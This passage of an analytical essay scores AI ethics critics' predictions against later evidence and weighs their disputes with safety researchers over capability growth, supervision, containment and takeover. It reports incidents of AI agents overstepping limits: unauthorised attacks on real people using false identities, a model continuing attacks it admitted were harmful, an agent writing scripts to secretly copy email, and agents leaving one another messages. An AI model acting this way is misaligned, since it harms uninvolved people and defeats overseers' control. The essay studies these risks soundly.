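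| Bender, 2024: correct output is "just by chance" | Models do far better than guessing | Wrong if she meant it literally |
| Hanna and Bender, 2025: productivity gains will prove illusory in 2026 | Companies and national statistics show clear gains | Partly right |
| Storm, 2025: the bubble is "about to burst" | Investment holds up for another year | Wrong about the timing |

### The warnings of 2021

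Developers have made the crudest bias rarer. The researcher Nazneen Rajani told Quanta Magazine that GPT-3 would answer no when she asked whether women should be allowed to vote. Commercial chatbots now seldom say such things, although in July 2025 the Indian Express reported that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had praised Hitler. Subtler bias has persisted. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models trained to avoid open prejudice and found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. For example, the models tended to recommend people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical jobs and people with white-sounding names for supervisory ones.

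Testing whether models amplify bias requires comparing their output with their training text, which most companies keep private. Bender and her co-authors had wanted developers to collect only as much data as they could afford to document, but the industry did the opposite. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the index's questions also changed between the two years. Bender's paper attributed poor documentation to "documentation debt", meaning that a dataset can grow too large for anyone to describe afterwards. Fear of copyright lawsuits and of helping competitors probably matters at least as much, since a company may know what it used and prefer not to say.

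The warning about misleading text covered uses such as term papers written to order, social media bots, and fake posts to make an extremist message board look busy. It is now common for students to write papers with language models and for spammers to run bots with them. Wikipedia banned AI-generated text from its articles in March 2026. OpenAI has repeatedly closed accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments for covert influence campaigns, though it says most of these campaigns reached few real people. It is much harder to know whether synthetic posts have recruited anyone to an extremist group.

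Some of these warnings described problems that had already appeared. Pointing them out was useful, but it took less foresight than predicting new ones. Researchers had measured bias in GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the paper's example of harm from a fluent mistranslation came from a real case. Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

Bender and colleagues made a riskier prediction about retraining. They worried that a model would preserve old ways of speaking while social movements changed the language around it, and thought the cost of computing alone would probably stop even large corporations from retraining often enough. Companies now release new models every few months, though some of these may be older models with further training, which the paper said might help. Cost has evidently not been the obstacle Bender and colleagues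 expected. However, frequent releases don't show whether newer models represent the language of social movements well.

Their warning about research was already coming true as they wrote. About 26 percent of the papers they sampled from three leading language-technology conferences since 2018 cited BERT, a model Google released that year. Anna Rogers, then a postdoctoral researcher, remembers her group deciding that "we will just have to work on BERT because that's what's trending". According to R. Thomas McCoy of Yale, ChatGPT eliminated "entire types of research" rather than single projects when it appeared.

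The reason for this second upheaval fits the warning less well. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on problems from his students' dissertations and thought he could reproduce five years of work in a month. When researchers abandon a problem because a product now solves it, their career plans are upset, but the field may lose little. The case that other research was neglected is stronger for languages with little digital text. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India says that in the year the paper came out, the field rather suddenly began to worry that it had neglected all but the top five languages.

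### Energy, water and mistakes in the evidence

*Stochastic Parrots* cited an estimate by Strubell and colleagues that training one translation model, including an automated search for its best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson and colleagues (2021) checked the records of the search and concluded that the estimate was 88 times too high. It had assumed less efficient equipment than was used and had overlooked that the search used small test models. Several of the researchers worked at Google, which had an interest in a low figure, but they had access to the search data.

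The broader warning has held up much better than the example. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 percent of global electricity use, and 485 in 2025, a rise of 17 percent. Bender has cited a figure of 460 for 2024, which comes from a different estimate. These totals cover everything that runs in a data centre, including video, email and banking.

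Companies don't publish AI's share, so researchers have to infer it. De Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence: Supply chain constraints and energy implications*, started from how many AI chips manufacturers could produce and how much power each one draws. He concluded that AI might account for up to a fifth of data centres' power demand at the end of 2024. A fifth of that year's total is 83 terawatt-hours. If AI were also responsible for the entire increase of 70 terawatt-hours in 2025, its share would still be just under a third:

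(83 + 70) / 485 ≈ 0.32

AI is therefore a fast-growing but still fairly small part of the world's electricity use. The burden on a town next to a new data centre can be far heavier than one would expect from the global percentage. The paper's question about who should bear that burden is about fairness, so it can't be answered by measuring total electricity use.

The critics' claims about water have been more embarrassing for them. In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the municipality's entire population. In November 2025 the writer Andy Masley pointed out that the calculation had treated official figures for the residents' consumption as litres when they were in cubic metres, making their consumption look a thousand times smaller than it was. Hao acknowledged the mistake and corrected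 it. The data centre would still have been a large new user of water in a dry region.

Bender made a milder overstatement in her 2024 lecture when she said that data centres need clean drinking water "that can't go back into the water supply". Many do evaporate drinking water, which is then lost to the local system, but others use treated wastewater or circulate the same water repeatedly. Errors like these don't refute the argument about corporate power for which Hao's book is better known, but they suggest that critics who rightly demand evidence from companies should check striking numbers just as carefully when those numbers support their own case.

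### Sums and bears

In December 2019 Bender and Koller had GPT-2 continue the words "Three plus five equals" five times. Four of the continuations gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", by which they meant any system trained only to predict text. This is probably the most precise prediction in the critics' work on language models, and it failed before Bender and Koller presented the paper.

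In May 2020 Brown, Mann and colleagues described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. OpenAI had trained the model only to predict text, so it met the definition. With some worked examples in its prompt, it got 100 percent of two-digit additions right and 80 percent of three-digit ones. The researchers searched the training data for the three-digit additions in their test and found fewer than 1 percent of them, so the model can't have memorised most of the answers.

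The original test was also weak. A few random completions can show that a model can do something, but not that it cannot, since a better prompt might have produced the right answer. Bender and Koller could still say that GPT-3 did not know what "three" means, but they had offered the sum as an example of something a model could not do without that knowledge.

Their bear prompt has fared little better. One of GPT-2's suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and then "run faster to the store". Another was to place the sticks over one's head until one's heart stopped. Current chatbots will probably answer the same prompt with ordinary safety advice, such as not to run. But chatbots have also learned from people's ratings, and some can search the web, so their answers don't test the claim about systems trained only on text. Bender and Koller wrote that the octopus's use of language would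 "eventually diverge" from that of someone who understands. That claim is hard to test in any case, because they gave no deadline and a defender can always propose a stranger emergency.

### Whether scaling was a dead end

In 2021 Bender and colleagues asked whether researchers who kept beating tests of understanding with larger and larger models had "been led down the garden path", and strongly implied that the answer was yes. They also correctly expected models to keep growing as long as size correlated with better performance.

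At the Computer History Museum in March 2025, Bender argued that tests that appear to measure reasoning measure only how closely a system models its training data. Her opponent, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, said that in a couple of years models had gone from school mathematics to problems that no human can solve alone. Results since then favour Bubeck. In July 2025, when the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI system had solved.

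Even this result needs some caution. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, and Epoch AI had to fix errors in 42 percent of all the problems. Coding benchmarks have had worse problems. OpenAI abandoned one of the best known, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026 after finding that leading models had seen some of its problems in training and that many of the tests OpenAI checked would reject correct programs. Bender's point about training data was fair for that benchmark, but it does not explain how models improved so much at programming in daily use. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* reports that experienced developers such as Andrej Karpathy noticed that models had crossed a new threshold in late 2025.

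Scale accounts for only part of these gains, because recent models have also learned from worked solutions and automatic checks. Someone who said in 2021 that larger models would need other kinds of training could claim to have been right. But the claim that the whole approach led away from useful abilities has turned out to be wrong.

### "Just by chance"

In her 2024 lecture, Bender compared asking a language model a question to asking a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives one of twenty fixed answers at random. If a model's correct answers came by chance, it would score about 25 percent on MMLU, a large exam with four options per question. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 86 percent.

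Storm, who shares much of Bender's view, provides further evidence against comparing language models to a Magic 8 ball. In a 2026 paper, Storm describes the models as pattern matchers that cannot reason, and reports that leading ones invent answers to roughly 3 to 8 percent of general factual questions. That error rate would be serious in a doctor's assistant, but it is far lower than a Magic 8 ball's. Bender also doubted that giving models good sources would help, because "paper mache of good data is still paper mache". The genetics model GeneGPT is a clear counterexample, since it did far better with databases than other models did without them.

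Bender may instead have meant that no part of the procedure is designed to produce true sentences, so a likely sentence is true only by luck. This reasonably describes a model trained only to predict text, but it fits less well once developers reward a model for answers that a checking program has confirmed. An audience told to think of a Magic 8 ball would also naturally take the remark to be about reliability.

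### Productivity

Hanna and Bender's forecast that productivity gains would prove illusory is the hardest to judge, because the answer depends on whether gains are measured for a task, a company or a country. The gains on single tasks are real. In studies listed by The Decoder, customer-service workers with an AI assistant resolved 14 to 15 percent more problems per hour, and developers at three companies completed about 26 percent more tasks. The less experienced customer-service workers benefited most. Most of these studies used models much weaker than today's.

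The best-known exception is METR's 2025 study, in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. This result comes closer than any other evidence to showing that AI's usefulness is an illusion. However, Platformer notes that the programmers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which predate the improvements of late 2025.

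Faster work doesn't always lead to more of what people want. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted the coding assistant Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced much more code at first, but this advantage soon faded, while their code stayed more complex and drew more warnings from quality-checking software. In a study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

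Companies report even smaller effects. Storm cites a survey by Yotzov and colleagues of 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Australia and Germany. About 80 percent of the firms using generative AI saw no measurable effect on jobs or productivity over three years. Tangermann (2026), in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, gives slightly higher shares. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of respondents reported some effect of AI on operating profit, little changed from 39 percent a year earlier, although the share of large companies scaling up AI agents had risen from 27 to 40 percent. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo sees no financial payoff outside the technology industry, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). Yet Fortune reports that 374 companies in the S&P 500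 mentioned AI on investor calls over a year, mostly in wholly positive terms. The gap between what companies tell investors and what they report in surveys is good evidence for what the critics say about hype.

It is weaker evidence that the gains don't exist. If AI saves a fifth of the time on a tenth of a company's work, the company saves 2 percent of its time overall, which few executives could detect. The Decoder adds that many firms don't measure office productivity, and that checking a model's output uses up some of the time saved.

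National statistics are no clearer. Output per hour has grown well in the United States, while total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently the economy turns all its inputs into output, has not, as Fortune (2026) reports. Economists commonly relate the two like this:

growth in output per hour = growth in total factor productivity + α × growth in capital per hour

Here α is capital's share of income. Building many data centres adds capital, which can raise output per hour even if AI makes nobody more efficient. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* gives a more ordinary explanation, that companies have been shedding workers they had kept on through 2020 and 2021 while waiting for demand to recover. The Congressional Budget Office has nevertheless begun to assume gains from AI in its forecasts. Computers also took years to show up in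 productivity figures, and Federal Reserve researchers quoted in Fortune say the start of a boom is usually obvious only in hindsight.

"Illusory" is therefore about right for AI's effect on most companies' profits in 2026, but wrong for its effect on many individual tasks. Hanna and Bender weren't alone in expecting little effect on profits. One of the forecasts for 2026 that Stanford HAI published was that more companies would admit AI had not yet raised productivity, except in areas such as programming.

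### The bubble

Bender's remark about what would happen when the bubble burst gave no date, so it can't be wrong yet. Storm wrote in 2025 that a crash was near and that language models had reached "peak GenAI", with rapidly diminishing returns from further scaling. More than a year later, Anthropic has completed the largest stock-market listing on record, and models have improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath. Storm was wrong about the peak and, on any ordinary reading of the prediction, about the timing of the crash.

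He may still be right that investors have paid too much. Prices are highest just before a crash, so a record share sale is poor evidence that there is no bubble. The technology could also work and investors still lose their money, as happened with railways and the early internet. In August, Lichtenberg (2026) was still comparing the AI economy to the dotcom bubble in *Why the AI economy is like a bad dating app*.

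### How much the score can prove

The statements in the table are not a random sample. Opponents of the critics remember the failed sum, which takes up less than a page at the end of a long paper, while admirers remember the warnings about bias. More than half the rows come from a single paper, and a different reader searching the same interviews and lectures could easily find a dozen statements that would make the critics look better or worse. A percentage calculated from the table would therefore have no clear meaning.

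Other researchers also failed to predict how good language models would become. Sam Bowman, who now works at Anthropic, says researchers generally assumed around 2019 that language models would not get much better than BERT without a new breakthrough. Christopher Potts of Stanford set out to show his colleagues that GPT-3 was a party trick, but had to admit that it wasn't. "I didn't predict it. I don't think anyone did," Callison-Burch told Quanta Magazine about ChatGPT.

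Enthusiasts have made the opposite mistake of predicting too much progress, and they have made it for longer. Pieraccini (2026), in *The AI Illusion*, recalls that Bill Gates repeatedly said speech recognition would soon be mainstream, with target dates from 2002 to 2015. Pieraccini worked in the field and says he made such promises himself. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

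The critics' predictions about how companies and users would behave have held up well, but their predictions about what models would be unable to do have held up badly. This record is too small to prove a general rule, but it is a reason to give their doubts about future capabilities less weight than their warnings about secrecy or misuse.

A fairer comparison would need forecasts with stated probabilities. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Bender and her co-authors wrote that frequent retraining "likely isn't feasible", and "likely" could mean 70 percent or 95 percent. If they were wrong, a 70 percent forecast would score 0.49 and a 95 percent forecast would score 0.90.

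## Disagreements with safety researchers that evidence could settle

AI ethics critics and AI safety researchers disagree about several matters of fact, and events in the next few years could change minds on both sides. For each disputed claim, the table lists evidence that should make critics more worried and evidence that should make safety researchers less worried, though neither side has agreed to these tests. Critics tend to doubt that AI capabilities will keep rising quickly and that AI systems will work unsupervised for long, but they tend to accept the other claims.

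| Proposition | Should worry critics more | Should reassure safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability will keep rising quickly | Agents keep getting better at long, messy work inside companies | Progress on such work stalls for a year or more while spending grows |
| AI systems will act over long periods without supervision | Companies let agents run for days on important work that nobody checks | Companies keep requiring approval, because mistakes cost more than the time saved |
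| Ordinary engineering and security will keep them controllable | Agents get past precautions that were in place and working | The same precautions hold against several generations of better models |
| There will be time to correct mistakes before a catastrophe | A dangerous ability appears without warning, or companies ignore the warnings | Companies stop after a small incident and wait until they have fixed the cause |
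| Fixing today's harms also reduces the larger risks | Companies with strong protections against present harms lose control of agents as often as others | Those companies lose control of agents less often |

### How fast capability is rising

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR gives agents tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each agent's results, which can be written as

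P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the agent's chance of completing a task, t is the time a skilled person needs for it, and β describes how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can manage, not how long the agent can run.

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with a larger set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days. This is strong evidence of fast progress on the kind of task METR tests, but the measure is nearing the highest values it can reliably give. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

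The estimates are imprecise even below that limit. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. For an 80 percent chance of success, the horizon is about 70 minutes. The lower figure matters more to someone who wants to hand over a day's work without checking it. But low reliability is less reassuring when thousands of agents can attempt the same break-in and only one has to succeed.

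Outsiders have also checked the statistics. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however he treated uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis's *General capability* (2026) argues that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of ability, as degrees do for temperature, so a steep curve shows that models are improving but not by how much.

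METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they come with clear instructions and a computer can usually mark the result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compared such measures with figures from inside AI companies. He projected the 80 percent horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had tested, the horizon doubled with each rise of about five points in the index. On real work, Naam found that agents succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The projected horizon was 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one, although he had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers are new to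 each project and take longer than the people who normally do the work.

AI agents are nonetheless improving quickly at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The company's own estimates support both sides, since agents still fail most of the longer tasks, as critics would expect, but their success rate on those tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

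AI may also be speeding up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic (interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's version of the Epoch index. METR credits mostly AI and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause, while Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right without the evidence that Anthropic withheld, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations even for those who saw it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

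Judgement is the hardest thing to measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new METR results that include much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models continued to improve on work that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when the models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If models are still this weak at judgement in two years, critics will have a good case that fast progress in coding does not carry over to research, but they will lose one of their best arguments if the weakness disappears.

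Forecasts of AI progress differ so widely that citing "the experts" settles very little. In late 2023, 2,778 AI researchers estimated when machines would have an even chance of being able to do all human work, and the middle half of their answers ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. In February 2026, 59 people prominent in work on existential risk forecast a somewhat easier milestone, the automation of more than 90 percent of jobs, and the middle half of their answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The second group is not a neutral panel, because people who already expect AI to be dangerous soon are more likely to work on existential risk. One of the shortest forecasts is from Paul Christiano, who said in November that AI systems could potentially take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause, according to the commentator thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

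### Whether people will leave agents unsupervised

Low reliability seems at first like a good reason to expect people to supervise AI agents closely. An agent with an 80 percent chance of getting each part of a ten-part job right will complete the job without a mistake only about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again can do much better, but a careful manager would still want to check its work.

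AI ethics critics have less reason than most people to expect managers to be careful. Raji and colleagues collected hundreds of cases in which organisations used software that didn't work, and Dutch officials acted on risk scores they could not explain. If organisations behave the same way with AI agents, they will leave agents unsupervised well before the agents are reliable. OpenAI had already left agents running for days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

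OpenAI's November figures suggest that supervision will get harder. In October, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. A person probably couldn't read everything that much AI use produces. But OpenAI also reports that people remain central to its research, and its agents' success rates ranged from 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run its models to 79 percent at monitoring training runs.

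Cost may decide whether companies have people watch their AI agents. Evgeny Zaretskov, a security officer quoted in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, points out that a company remains accountable for an agent it chose and connected to its systems. If companies had to pay for the damage their agents cause, more of them would probably pay someone to watch the agents. The better test is therefore what companies do with agents on important work, rather than what the agents can do.

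### Whether ordinary precautions are enough

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or projects outside the exercise, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. In the worst case, an agent tried to tamper with a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the agents used models from both companies.

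Better containment would almost certainly have prevented these actions. The Institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to test the limits of what the models could do, so 10 in 122 does not measure how often products on sale would fail. Anthropic said its systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. ITPro reports that monitoring and controls were lacking in every documented incident of this kind, which is what critics such as Heidy Khlaaf would expect. On this evidence, nobody has yet shown that an agent can defeat good precautions.

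The Institute's follow-up in October is less reassuring, because it tested the model's behaviour rather than the barriers around it. Researchers gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a summary of the attack so far and clear evidence that the target was a real person unconnected to the exercise. The model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. It sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. Less capable Anthropic models reasoned their way to the convenient conclusion less often. The experiment tested only one company's models, and it started in the middle of an attack, which may have made the model likelier to continue. But it suggests that developers can't rely on telling an agent where to stop, and that this problem could grow as models improve.

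Containment can also make agents less useful. A test can run without an internet connection, but an agent that answers someone's email needs access to their email. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what models can do, and that nobody can contain what they can't see. In a case that OpenAI disclosed in November, one of its agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, as Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports. Blocking the agent's access to email would have prevented any leak but also made it useless for email work.

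The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. The July break-in was arguably one of them, but OpenAI stopped its agents once it understood what they were doing. Safety researchers fear a case in which a developer notices what its agents are doing but cannot stop them.

An independent laboratory could test this fairly directly by running each new generation of models under the same precautions and publishing how often agents escape. Counting incidents in the news can't settle the question, because the count also rises when companies run more agents or report more honestly.

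### Physical limits and checkpoints

Even if an agent escaped, it might not be able to do anything catastrophic before people stopped it. Richards and colleagues give the fullest argument for this in their 2023 essay. They first reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and helped cause a mass extinction, and many of the species that died out were probably more intelligent than plants. Their main argument then runs roughly as follows:

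1. When one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the environment.
2. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and networks.
3. AI cannot hunt people. It could kill large numbers only if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, and governments can refuse to build such systems.
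4. AI's effect on the climate is up to people, who decide how many data centres to build.
5. AI could manage without people only if machines ran everything from mines to chip factories. Robots improve more slowly than software, so this would take a long time, and people could intervene at every major step.
6. AI acting on its own therefore cannot cause human extinction in any of the ways that past extinctions have happened.

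They add that a superintelligent system would understand that it depends on people and would try to preserve them, as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen.

AI's dependence on people is a serious problem for stories in which an AI kills everyone within days, since its power stations would soon fail. It is a weaker answer to the fear that people will lose control, because an AI could need human workers without leaving them in charge. Farmers depend on dairy cows, but the cows have no say in how the farm is run. Richards and colleagues also accept that an AI might persuade people to build power plants or use weapons for it, in which case it would not need robots. The claim about robots is the easiest to check. If machines began to build and maintain data centres with few human workers, one of the main physical limits would be disappearing.

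Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument about checkpoints from this essay and from remarks by others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Most of them are philosophers, and Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. In their version:

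1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing through several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, the loss of human control over the resources it needs, the creation of a fully automated economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. People can therefore prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

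Swoboda and colleagues accept that there will be important checkpoints, but they dispute which of those in step 2 would still work, and so whether step 3 holds for all of them. They argue that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, break into weapons systems that nobody had given it access to, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This follows fairly easily from their definition, on which a superintelligence greatly exceeds people in nearly every area, including planning and persuasion. Their argument doesn't show that anyone can build such a system, or that it could keep a power grid running without human help. An off switch looks much more useful against a system that is only as able as a good human expert.

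Swoboda and colleagues think the most promising checkpoint is the decision whether to build a dangerous system, but they doubt that developers will meet its two requirements, which are to recognise the danger beforehand and to cooperate in avoiding it. New abilities have surprised developers, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter requested. The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and held back a model, so a company can stop after a warning. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary slowdown, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but the head of Nvidia and President Trump did not. A lasting, verified slowdown would be much stronger evidence for the checkpoints than statements of support.

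The conclusion in step 4 is also only that people can prevent the threat. The warnings that Dutch officials and OpenAI missed are reasons to doubt that people will do so.

### Whether fixing today's harms reduces the larger risks

Richards and colleagues think that work on present problems may also prevent an extinction that they consider improbable anyway. Swoboda and colleagues examine a more ambitious version, which they call the argument from human frailty. By frailty they mean ordinary limits such as ignorance, carelessness and selfishness, in organisations as well as individuals:

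1. AI can pose an existential risk only where human frailty contributes to it.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant kinds of frailty.
3. People can therefore reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those kinds of frailty anyway.
5. If all this is true, there is little need to spend much on studying scenarios in which AI takes over.
6. There is therefore little need to spend much on them.

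Swoboda and colleagues question step 1 with the example of researchers who each act sensibly but whose separate results become dangerous when combined. A defender could call the failure to coordinate a kind of frailty too, but if every harm from technology counts as frailty, step 1 is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. Step 2 is also open to question, because people may be unable to overcome some of their limits well enough to control a very capable system.

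They find step 5 the least convincing, because people may need to study takeover scenarios to discover which kinds of frailty matter. The objection seems right, since a bias audit would not have warned OpenAI that its agents might leave messages for one another.

Fixing one problem can even cause another. OpenAI thinks that its email incident may have resulted from training models to resist prompt injection, a familiar security threat in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The company is uncertain about this explanation.

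Some measures would help with both kinds of danger. On 16 October, American security agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent goes significantly beyond its task or human oversight without anyone directing it to. Eurasia Review argues for shared records of such incidents and near misses, covering the agent's task, the limit it crossed, how people contained it and what harm followed. Critics have long wanted companies to disclose failures, and the same records would help safety researchers find out whether control is getting harder. They could also show whether companies that treat workers and customers well have fewer such incidents, which nobody currently knows.

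### How estimates can differ a hundredfold

A chain of conditional probabilities shows how these disagreements combine. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control, someone can multiply the chance of each step, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

All the numbers in the table are invented, and so are the three people.

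| Step | Safety researcher | Khadija, a critic | Tom, a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: developers build agents that do months of expert work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| B: organisations leave them largely unsupervised | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C: an agent escapes control despite ordinary precautions | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| D: people fail to regain control before a catastrophe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

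Khadija disagrees with the safety researcher only about whether precautions will fail, yet her estimate is a hundred times lower. Tom reaches the same figure as Khadija by being ten times more doubtful than the researcher about capability and ten times more doubtful about escape. If developers built agents with that capability tomorrow, Tom's estimate would rise to 2 percent and Khadija's to only 0.2 percent.

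Critics reject different steps. Bender and Hanna doubt that developers will build such capable systems. Richards and colleagues grant a superintelligence for the sake of argument but doubt that it could manage without people or act before people stopped it. Critics most consistently reject step C, in which an AI system escapes human control despite ordinary precautions. Bristow and colleagues also found the deepest disagreement there.

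Such a calculation is only as good as its steps. People who split a chain into many steps often give each one a modest probability and end up with a tiny total, because they forget that later steps become more likely once earlier ones have happened. This chain also leaves out catastrophes that people cause deliberately with AI. The calculation is still useful for finding evidence that would change someone's mind. For Khadija, a single well-documented escape from a properly secured and monitored system would matter far more than another record benchmark score.

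## Disagreements with safety researchers about values

Even if Khadija, Tom and the safety researcher agreed on every number in their chains, they could still disagree about what to fund. A forecast estimates how likely a harm is, but doesn't settle how much the harm matters or who may decide to risk it.

Bristow and colleagues describe the safety researchers' priorities as mainly utilitarian and the critics' as prioritarian or egalitarian. Utilitarians try to do the most good in total, prioritarians give extra weight to helping people who are badly off, and egalitarians care about the gap between those people and everyone else. These labels are based on what each group works on, so individual researchers may hold different principles.

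### Two programmes

Imagine a government that can pay for only one of two programmes. The first will certainly prevent 100,000 deaths. The second will cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. These numbers are invented. About 8.2 billion people are now alive, so the second programme prevents, on average,

0.001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8,200,000 deaths

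In 999 cases out of 1,000 it makes no difference, and in the remaining case it saves everyone. On this count it does 82 times as much good as the first programme, without counting anyone who is not yet born. The two programmes come out equal when the cut in risk is

100,000 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.000012

or about 0.0012 percentage points. Someone who gives every expected death the same weight should choose the second programme if it cuts the risk by more than that.

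### Doubtful estimates and the burden of proof

Most people would distrust the figure of 0.1 points. If they think the second programme either works as promised or does nothing, they should still choose it as long as they give it more than a 1.2 percent chance of working.

Doubt about the size of the risk makes more difference. Suppose the programme removes a hundredth of the risk. The safety researcher, who put the risk at 10 percent, would expect a cut of 0.1 percentage points. Khadija and Tom, who put it at 0.1 percent, would expect a cut of 0.001 points, or 82,000 fewer expected deaths, so they should choose the first programme. All three value lives in the same way, and they disagree about funding only because they disagree about the facts.

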